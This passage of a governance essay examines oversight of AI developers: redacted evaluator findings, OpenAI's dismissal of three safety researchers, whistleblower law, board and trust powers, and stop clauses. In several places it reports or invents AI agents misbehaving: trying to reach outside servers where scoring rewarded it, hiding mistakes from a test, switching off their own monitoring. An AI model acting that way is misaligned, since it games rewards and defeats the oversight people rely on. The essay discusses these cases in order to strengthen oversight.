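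The developer asks to remove the whole paragraph as confidential. Paragraph 4 doesn't allow this, because the text describes an incident and how serious it was. The developer then asks to remove the name of the setting, which it has not yet repaired, and the evaluator agrees under ground (c). It also asks to remove the last sentence under ground (d), since competitors might copy the scoring method.

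The evaluator objects to losing the last sentence, because the scoring helps to explain why the agents misbehaved. The referee decides that less precise wording will do, and the public reads:

> For nine days in March, the monitoring system failed to record 31 percent of agent sessions in the Model K training run, because a restart had switched off [redacted: unrepaired system]. We examined backups of 400 unrecorded sessions. In 14 of them, agents tried to reach outside servers. Most of these attempts were in tasks whose scoring rewarded them [details redacted: competitor].

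A reader can still tell that agents tried to reach outside servers in 3.5 percent of the sessions examined, and that the developer's scoring probably contributed. Once the evaluator has confirmed the repair, it can restore the name of the setting.

Under the actual agreements, evaluators could publish different amounts of the same finding. If Model K were internal-only, Transluce could publish none of it, although OpenAI's board committee would read it in full. If Apollo had learned about the scoring only from an engineer, it would need independent evidence or an attestation before publishing the finding's last sentence. Under the summer pilot's terms, the public might have learned only that the evaluators had found weaknesses in the monitoring.

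## Protecting employees who talk to overseers

A redaction clause matters only once evaluators have found something to report, and they often need employees to show them where to look. Employees know which test failed before it passed, which of two databases is complete, and which question nobody has asked. They also know which files worried the people who made them, which an outsider couldn't learn from even a full index of records.

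Overseers with legal powers still depend on employees for information. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. This is one side's account in a lawsuit. An official without a full list of incidents can't easily tell what is missing, but an employee may be able to.

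Employees also take the greatest personal risk. An evaluator may lose one project, but an engineer can lose her salary, her shares and her career. She is not a party to the contract between the evaluator and the developer, and her own contract usually forbids her to share confidential information. She has to guess which disclosures count as leaks if nobody has told her.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

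OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, also worked on that investigation. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

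The dispute began over chains of thought. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, some AI company workers were discussing new model designs that would write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed their proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised the two to talk about it.

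Meanwhile, METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the Hugging Face logs. Korbak wrote to him through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

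OpenAI said that day that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. On 7 October, a research executive told staff in a memo that the company does not fire people for raising concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their reply, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the next day. They addressed it to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise of access for evaluators, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October in a statement printed by The Indian Express (2026). They agreed about monitoring and promised contracts with outside assessors soon, but stood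 by the dismissals, citing "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter".

### Where the accounts differ

| Point | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Outside contacts | OpenAI told Korbak that the reason was how he communicated with METR, and told Balesni that he spoke too much to safety organisations. Both say these contacts were part of their jobs | The three broke clear policies on sensitive information |
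| Signal | Leaders cited disappearing messages as a reason. Korbak calls them a basic security practice | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the sole reason |
| An executive's email | OpenAI gave Wang access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not a problem |
| The article about Astra | None of the three was the source | The company has not publicly named a source |
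| Motive | Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests | The decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out |
| Explanation | Nothing in writing | The company generally keeps employment matters private |

Nobody disputes that Korbak's job included talking to METR, that some of the researchers used Signal, or that OpenAI had given Wang access to the executive's email. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

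OpenAI denies punishing people for speaking out, while Korbak and Balesni recall being told that they had talked to outsiders too much or in the wrong way, and both accounts could be true. OpenAI did tolerate a lot of criticism. Korbak had posted, as thezvi recounts, that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slower AI development, so OpenAI can hardly have been dismissing people just for signing it. But a company can tolerate public criticism and still punish private contact with evaluators, which a pact with evaluators depends on.

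Outsiders don't know what the vanished messages contained or what else the investigation found. They also can't tell whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who broke the same rules while working on, say, advertising, which would be the best test of whether the stated reasons were a pretext. Balesni invited OpenAI to send the three any specific concerns directly, but expected it wouldn't, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

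The abruptness could have an innocent explanation. Weeks earlier, the authorities had arrested a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI, so its security staff had good reason to be nervous. Balesni later wrote that part of him wished the cause had been a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer (The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*).

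The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but METR was one of the four evaluators it signed in November. Their related fear, that evaluators would get much narrower access, has more support. According to thezvi, Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week, and asking colleagues why any negotiation was needed after Altman's promise.

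### Why the pact suffers under either account

The researchers say OpenAI fired people for doing work it had assigned them. OpenAI says it removed three people for breaking its rules, but it has never explained which acts broke them. Under either account, an engineer who gets a question from an evaluator doesn't know which answer could get her fired.

Even a small risk of dismissal can keep an employee from talking to overseers. Suppose her job and unvested shares are worth $2 million to her, and she thinks a frank conversation has a 1 percent chance of getting her dismissed. Her expected loss is $20,000, and she gains nothing personally by talking. If clear rules cut the chance to 0.1 percent, the expected loss falls to $2,000, which many conscientious people would accept.

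The company is also worse off when the rules are unclear, because it can't tell leaks from permitted conversations. Suppose 100 employees discuss work with outside researchers on private apps, and one of them is leaking secrets. If the company finds such a chat on an employee's phone, there is only a 1 percent chance that the employee is the leaker. If the company provides an approved channel and all but four of the innocent employees switch to it, only five people remain on private apps, and the chance rises to 20 percent. Disappearing messages make matters worse for everyone, since an honest employee can't use them to clear her name.

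Some evidence suggests that the dismissals have frightened OpenAI's staff, but it is weak. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, but he is an interested party reporting what others told him. thezvi noticed that people at OpenAI were not commenting on the case, which could be due to fear or legal advice. OpenAI's research leaders said that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations.

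OpenAI's agreement with the letter's recommendations is weak evidence that it means to follow them because, as thezvi pointed out, the company would have expressed support either way. He regards clear, good rules on outside contacts as a key early test. The November terms include some of these rules, such as approved interviewees and a process for attestations, but they mainly protect the company's information. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition against retaliation protects evaluators but not the employees who talk to them.

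### How employees won the right to criticise

OpenAI once restricted its former employees much more severely. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper described an exit agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars, according to Piper, as quoted by Willison. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had given up equity so that he could still criticise OpenAI (Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*).

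OpenAI withdrew the terms after they became public. Confiscating a critic's shares would have looked terrible, so the agreement probably worked mostly by making people careful. Vague rules about outside contacts can also make people careful, even if nobody has to sign them.

In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", as reported in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They asked AI companies for four things:

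1. No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of vested pay for such criticism.
2. An anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. A culture of open criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth request is the hardest for a developer to accept because it lets the employee decide when the other channels have failed. The second request is easier to accept and covers most of what an embedded evaluator needs.

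An earlier dismissal may help to explain OpenAI's silence in 2026. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, he also said OpenAI had told him explicitly that he would have kept his job if he had not sent the board a memo about poor security. thezvi thinks that giving this reason made the company look worse. If giving reasons only brings a company more criticism, it will stop giving them, so overseers should get it to promise written reasons before any dispute arises.

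### What the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, and the signatories of the 2024 letter objected that many AI risks were not yet regulated. California partly addressed this with SB 53, its frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026.

| Law | Who it covers | Which disclosures | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague covered by the law who can investigate or fix the problem |
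| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, former staff and others who learned of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act | The company's internal channel or public authorities. The public only in limited cases, such as imminent danger |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US Senate bill of May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let someone steal the technology, and failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company who can act |

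SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on each report to the employee who made it. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

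SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures. An OpenAI safety employee who tells the attorney general about a catastrophic danger has strong protection, but she has none under SB 53 if she tells METR the same thing. Korbak might be able to argue that OpenAI punished him for the warnings he gave inside the company, but his messages to Greenblatt would probably not be protected.

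The European rules cover more people, and the EU's AI Office runs an online tool for reporting breaches anonymously. But the rules protect reports of breaches, not general worries about safety, and would do little to help someone fired in San Francisco. The federal bill would protect contractors, as well as reports of dangers that break no law. Neither chamber of Congress is known to have passed it, and it wouldn't cover conversations with private evaluators either.

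A contract therefore has to protect these conversations. The employee should be able to enforce the protection herself, because an evaluator that wants to be invited back may be reluctant to enforce it for her.

### A procedure for conversations with evaluators

The following rules would fit into an embedded evaluation agreement, and every employee it covers would get a copy. The time limits are suggestions.

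1. Before the evaluators arrive, the developer gives each employee written authority to speak to them. It names the evaluators, the approved channels and someone who can answer questions about the limits.
2. The authority lists protected topics: incidents and near misses, failed or missing safety tests, gaps in monitoring, broken commitments, and pressure to change a finding. It also lists closed topics, such as model architecture and customer data.
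3. The employee and the evaluator log the date, the people present and the topic, but not what anyone said. A trustee keeps the log, and the developer can see entries only while investigating a specific leak. Approved channels preserve messages.
4. An employee who strays onto a closed topic by accident and reports it within one working day keeps her job.
5. Before the developer dismisses anyone who has spoken to evaluators in the past year, an independent reviewer examines the evidence and hears the employee. The board's safety committee and the evaluators choose the reviewer together. The developer has to show that it would have dismissed someone who had done the same thing without talking to evaluators.
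6. The reviewer decides within ten working days. Until then, the developer may close the employee's accounts and suspend her on full pay. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the suspension continues.
7. The developer gives its reasons in writing, naming the rule, the act and the date. The employee may publish them after the developer has removed any trade secrets.

Suspension lets the company cut off a real spy within minutes, which answers the most serious objection to a review. Written reasons don't have to violate anyone's privacy, because the employee decides whether to publish them. The log is the riskiest part because it could help a developer identify a source, so employees still need an anonymous channel for the most sensitive reports.

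Suppose an engineer named Lena has lunch with Omar, an embedded evaluator. She tells him that a model failed a test of whether it hides its mistakes, and that the company retrained it and put only the second, better result in its safety report. Missing test results are a protected topic. While explaining how the retraining worked, she mentions that the model now does part of its reasoning in a form that people can't read. Omar stops her, because model architecture is a closed topic. They log the lunch under "missing test results", and Lena reports her slip that afternoon.

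Three weeks later, a newspaper describes the new architecture in detail. The company's security staff find that Lena had lunch with an evaluator and want to dismiss her. The company suspends her on full pay and sends the case to the reviewer, who compares the article with her report and Omar's notes. The article includes two diagrams and the name of a component, and Lena had mentioned neither. She had also reported the slip on time, so the reviewer rejects the dismissal.

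If the reviewer had found the diagrams in messages from Lena to the reporter, the company could have dismissed her and would have named those messages in its written reasons. Her colleagues could then have kept telling Omar about failed tests without wondering whether she had lost her job for doing the same.

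## Giving internal overseers power that lasts

Lena kept her job because a board committee had helped to choose an independent reviewer and the company accepted the reviewer's decision. Many internal overseers have similar rights on paper, but whether they can use those rights against the company's executives often depends on people outside any committee.

### Formal and practical power

An overseer's formal power is what the rules allow it to do, such as cast a vote, veto a release or spend from a budget. Its practical power is the chance that other people will carry out its decisions and that those decisions will last. A board's vote to withdraw a model has a lasting effect only if engineers take the model down, the cloud supplier keeps the company's other systems running, and investors keep funding the company.

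Any of these groups can refuse or leave. If each had a 0.8 chance of cooperating and they decided independently, all three would cooperate about half the time. But they watch one another, so they tend to make the same choice, and the overseer may have either full support or almost none.

### The promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and board member, led it with Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the problem and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Later in the announcement, OpenAI said the compute would be spread over the four years and that it expected many teams to contribute.

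This wording fixed the amount in July 2023, so the promise would not grow with the company. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power and planned to use 25 a year. The safety work would get 5 units a year, or a fifth of the total. If the company then bought more computers and doubled its use every year, those 5 units would be 10 percent of the total in the second year and 2.5 percent in the fourth. OpenAI also gave no schedule, so it could have delivered almost nothing for three years and still claimed to be on track.

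Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised computing power and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That figure is second-hand and means little without knowing the total. If the total is what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, delivering the promised computing power at a steady rate would have given the team about 4 percent in its ten months.

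Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold the team's work into its broader research.

OpenAI later told US senators that the promise had always covered safety work across the company. The mention of "many teams" partly supports this, but many people had thought the computing power was mainly for the new team, and OpenAI had done little to correct them.

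The team had a budget for computing power, but the company's leaders had to approve each request. The team's own leaders could quit in protest, but that left nobody to claim the rest of the promised computing power. A developer could make such a promise more reliable by reserving a share of each month's computing power for the team, letting a board committee read the usage logs, and adding any shortfall to the next month's share. If the team's leaders quit, their successors should be entitled to any computing power the company still owes the team.

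### Five days in November 2023

Sutskever also helped remove Altman. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, which was supposed to let them put safety first. They had the votes to dismiss the chief executive, but they lost control of the company within days.

| Day | What happened | Who had the leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | The board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit after losing his post as board chair | The board, which alone could appoint a chief executive |
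| Saturday and Sunday | Investors and executives pressed for Altman's return. Talks failed, and the board hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive | The board had the votes, but investors had the money and staff did the work |
| Monday 20 November | Microsoft offered to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. Employees threatened in a letter to follow them unless the board resigned, and more than 700 of about 770 eventually signed | Microsoft and the staff |
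| Tuesday 21 November | Altman agreed to return under a new board | Altman and his supporters, though the old directors could still bargain over the terms |

Microsoft's offer and the employees' letter strengthened each other. An engineer who resigned alone would have lost her salary and perhaps her shares, but Microsoft was offering the signatories jobs. The letter showed Microsoft that it could get most of OpenAI's staff without buying the company. Microsoft was also OpenAI's main investor and supplied its computers, so the board could hardly break with it.

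The staff also had money at stake. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, they held valuable equity, and the dismissal seemed likely to sink a valuation of more than $80 billion. Even Sutskever signed the letter, as did Mira Murati, whom the board had named interim chief executive on the Friday.

During those five days the board never explained publicly what Altman had been less than candid about. The directors may have been following legal advice or protecting employees who had confided in them. But without an explanation, staff had to weigh an obvious threat to their jobs and shares against a reason for the firing that they couldn't judge. A good explanation might not have won over people with so much to lose, but it would have given the undecided a reason to wait. The board could have prepared a confidential account for Microsoft and the interim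 chief executive before it voted.

In return for giving way, the old directors got Altman to come back without a board seat and accept an independent investigation, though he regained the seat the following March. Two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

### OpenAI's committee after the restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. The nonprofit above it, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the plan. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office had secured concessions to ensure OpenAI would prioritise safety.

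The main conditions for internal oversight are these:

- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can stop the release of a product, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission. Under the agreement OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), they may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
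- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings and receives all the safety and security information that its directors get, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.
- Within a year, at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, must not also sit on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists this condition.
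- The nonprofit must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before anyone restricts its governance rights. They reserved the right to go to court if a dispute arises, according to *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.
- Members of the nonprofit's board must check in with the attorneys general twice a year, and senior people from the company must do so every quarter.

These terms would have helped OpenAI's 2023 board. State officials don't hold OpenAI shares or need its computers, so they have much less reason to back down if staff threaten to leave. The notice period also makes it harder for executives to strip the nonprofit of its powers over a weekend. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise opposition to the restructuring, called the mission-only rule and the committee's authority "silver linings".

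But the notice rule covers only the nonprofit's legal rights, and the nonprofit may be unwilling to use them. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Only two of its directors have to stay off the company's board, so most can serve on both boards and would then have to overrule their own decisions. The foundation also owns about a quarter of the company, so it would become poorer if a safety decision hurt the share price.

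The mission-only rule also leaves room for argument. Somebody first has to decide whether a question concerns safety. A director who believes humanity is better off if OpenAI leads the field can vote to launch a risky model without mentioning profit.

The committee still had a formal role in late 2026. Under the November terms, Transluce can take disputes to it directly. The deadline for the two separate directors was 28 October 2026, and anyone can check this condition by comparing the two boards' members. The committee's clearest power is over releases, but that power comes too late if a model causes harm during training or internal use.

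### Who controls Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave an outside body power over its board, but no direct power over its executives. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They hold a special share, Class T, which lets them elect and remove some directors. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023, for one-year terms, and the trustees now choose their own successors. When the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that the trustees select new members "in consultation with Anthropic".

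The trust's influence was meant to grow as the company did. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, it chose one of five directors in late 2023 and was due to choose three by November 2024. An earlier version of the company's charter tied some of this growth to fundraising milestones, including one at $6 billion, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. By the time of Anthropic's stock-market filing in 2026, the trust could elect a majority of the board.

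The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. They would have to persuade their chosen directors to do it, or replace them with people who would. In 2023 Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, assured worried investors and clients that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic, but Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with the company as it designed the trust, thought it could happen.

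The indirect design makes a sudden crisis less likely, but it also gives executives time to organise against the trustees, who have to win over or replace several directors before they can affect the company's models. The trust has a right to advance notice of some major corporate changes, but Anthropic doesn't expect it to intervene in day-to-day decisions.

Changing the trust normally requires the consent of the trustees and of either the board or the other stockholders. But Anthropic included a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic reasoned that nobody gets an experimental structure right on the first try, which is fair, but investors could use the same clause to remove an overseer that had started to cost them money. *Maybe Anthropic's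 Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised this worry while the size of the supermajority was still unpublished.

### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of about $2 trillion. The trust kept its board majority, but the seven co-founders gained control of most other votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that they hold, through a company called Founder LLC, a single share with 50.1 percent of the voting power on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The ordinary shares sold to the public carry the other 49.9 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

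If the 2023 failsafe still applies and counts votes in this way, outside investors cannot override the trust without the founders. The founders also own about 10 percent of the company, which would give them roughly 55 percent of the votes. If the required supermajority were 75 percent, they would need another 20 points, or about 44 percent of everyone else's votes. The listing has therefore made the trust safer from outside investors than from the founders, who include the chief executive and the president.

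The founders also have some influence over the rest of the board. Because the trust elects most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require it to have an independent nominating committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in late October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

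Investors, suppliers and staff can still put pressure on the directors. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), and would probably still owe many of those payments during a pause. Google is both a supplier and an investor. If news of a halted training run cut the share price by 10 percent, shareholders would lose about $200 billion on paper, including about $20 billion lost by the founders. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, so much of their loss would fall on charities, but employees who hold shares would also lose money.

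The listing helps the overseers in some ways. It raised more than $107 billion, including a private sale of shares, so Anthropic can stay in business for now without pleasing new investors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company has warned shareholders it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. Investors who bought after reading that warning have less reason to complain if the company does so.

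But experts quoted in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think the company has wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come if that benefit becomes costly. Anthropic's founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it leads in technology and sales, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). A trustee who shares this belief could sincerely oppose a pause that an outsider would think necessary.

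### What internal overseers owe in return

Executives who accept a check on their power need to know how the overseers will use it. An overseer should give reasons for stopping anything, and should write them down before it acts. The full version can go to the chief executive, the board and perhaps the main supplier, while staff get a shorter one without names or secrets. In an invented case, the staff version might read:

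> The safety committee has paused the release of Model K until 6 p.m. on Friday. In two of five tests, the model switched off its own monitoring, and nobody has yet explained why. The pause will end early if the safety team fixes the cause or shows that the tests were faulty. The committee will meet on Thursday and tell all staff its decision that day.

A worried engineer can disagree with this notice, but she can see that the committee isn't trying to take over the company, and she knows when she will hear more.

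Overseers also owe developers notice, so a committee that expects to ask for a new test should say so when planning starts. A demand made just before a launch looks like an ambush. In an emergency, the committee can act first and explain within a day. It should also be discreet, because executives who read their private doubts in a newspaper will stop sharing them. But discretion shouldn't stop the committee from telling regulators about a serious danger.

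Finally, overseers have to decide on time. A committee whose members are hard to reach can block a release just by failing to meet, which is unfair to the developer and makes executives look for ways around the committee. At least two members should be on call, with authority to act for the rest until the full committee can meet.

### Whether insiders should hold a veto

Insiders can see problems while there is still time to fix them. An outside evaluator may need weeks to get a training record that a safety lead can open in a minute, and a court may take months. A veto also changes how teams behave long before anyone uses it, since a product team that expects hard questions from a safety committee will probably run the tests earlier.

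On the other hand, insiders depend on the company for their pay and reputation, so they may never dare to use the veto. The public may then feel safer than it should because an overseer holds one. Engineers may also become less candid if mentioning a passing worry can stop a launch. Overseers can also make mistakes, and trustees who choose their own successors don't answer to voters or customers, so a bad judgement could last for years.

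Whether a veto is worthwhile depends largely on how long it lasts. Suppose a two-week delay would cost a developer $200 million, and the harm it might prevent would cost $10 billion. The delay is worthwhile if it has more than a 2 percent chance of preventing the harm. If cancelling the model would cost $5 billion, the chance has to exceed 50 percent, and overseers rarely have enough evidence at the start to show that it does.

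It therefore makes sense to let a small committee order a short hold on its own and to require a vote of the full board for anything longer. A short hold also gives investors and staff less reason to revolt. The committee will find the power easier to use if it orders a hold every few months than if it has never ordered one. To keep executives from waiting out the hold, the committee should be able to renew it once if the company hasn't supplied the evidence the committee asked for.

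### A test for this weekend

One test of an internal overseer is whether it could stop a training run this weekend, confirm that the run had stopped, and still be in place a week later.

| Overseer | Could it stop the run? | Would it know? | Would it survive the week? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023–24 | No. It couldn't even secure its own computing power | Perhaps, through colleagues | Doubtful. It didn't outlast its leaders' departure |
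| OpenAI's board, November 2023 | In law, yes, but only if executives and staff obeyed | Only if staff told it | No. It lost control in five days |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, late 2026 | Doubtful. Its clearest power is over releases | Partly. Its chair gets the directors' safety information, which the company supplies | Probably, given the notice rule and the attorneys general |
| Anthropic's trust, late 2026 | Not directly. It would have to work through directors | Only if directors or executives told it | Probably, unless the founders and many other shareholders turned on it |

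The two bodies that exist today would probably last longer than their predecessors, but neither has a clear way to stop a run by Sunday night. To do that, an overseer needs the phone number of an on-duty engineer with written orders to obey it. It also needs its own access to the computers' usage logs, because a manager could move the work to another cluster and report that the run had ended. Its members need fixed terms and a budget paid a year in advance.

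A developer can test this on a small, unimportant run. The committee chooses the run and orders it stopped on a Saturday, without warning the managers. On Monday it compares the managers' reports with the logs.

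## Writing a promise to stop

An engineer with standing orders to obey a safety committee can halt a training run in minutes, but the committee still has to know when to give the order. A stop clause specifies when, before anyone knows which model it will delay or how much the delay will cost. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted parts of their work in the second half of 2026, mostly on their own judgement rather than because a clause required it. Earlier that year, Anthropic had withdrawn the industry's best-known promise to pause.

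### The parts of a stop clause

A complete clause has eight parts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule that the company applies to its most capable models during training and testing. The rule has most of the eight parts.

| Part | What it settles | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event starts the process | A likely violation of a critical security boundary |
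| Measurement | How anyone finds out | Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it works, and automated investigators follow up |
| Declaration | Who decides that the trigger has occurred | The monitoring system raises the alert. The safety, security and research teams can dismiss it as a false alarm |
| Scope | What must halt | The activity that caused the alert |
| Deadline | How long the overseers have to decide | 30 minutes |
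| Default rule | What happens if they haven't decided by then | The teams pause the activity |
| Restart | What the developer must show before it resumes | Not stated |
| Amendment | Who may change the clause, and with what notice | Not stated |

The best part of this rule is that work stops by default if the teams can't agree whether an alert is real, so nobody gains by prolonging the argument. The trigger also doesn't depend on a worried employee speaking up. It relies on monitoring, which OpenAI estimates uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. The rule is weaker on enforcement, because OpenAI says only that the teams are "expected to" pause, and nobody outside the company takes part.

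Thirty minutes suits a break-in that is already under way. Judging whether a model is safe to keep training takes days, which makes it harder to choose what happens if nobody decides in time. If work resumes by default, the developer can get it restarted by handing over its records slowly. If work stays stopped, a slow overseer can block the model. A fairer default depends on who is late. The stop can continue for as long as the developer owes evidence. Once the developer has supplied it, if the overseer misses the deadline, a named deputy can decide instead.

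A clause should list training, internal use and release separately. Halting only training leaves earlier checkpoints in use, and halting only a release leaves the model in use inside the company. Anthropic has said that keeping a system in-house does not remove the risks, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

A developer can also make waiting the default for every model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. This lets the developer hold a model back without proof that it is dangerous. But these reviews can't catch a model that becomes dangerous between them, for example halfway through a long training run, so a developer also needs a stop clause. OpenAI also did not firmly define its overseers'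 role in the reviews, writing that its decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original pledge, in which Anthropic wrote that the levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

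The company kept the pledge for more than two years but loosened some of the parts around it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) records the main steps:

- In October 2024, Anthropic replaced fixed tests for dangerous capabilities with a general argument that a model was still far from the danger thresholds. It also extended one limit on the time between full assessments from three months to six. It restated its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".
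- In March 2025, it gave up a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below.
- On 14 May 2025, it narrowed the security standard for ASL-3 so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

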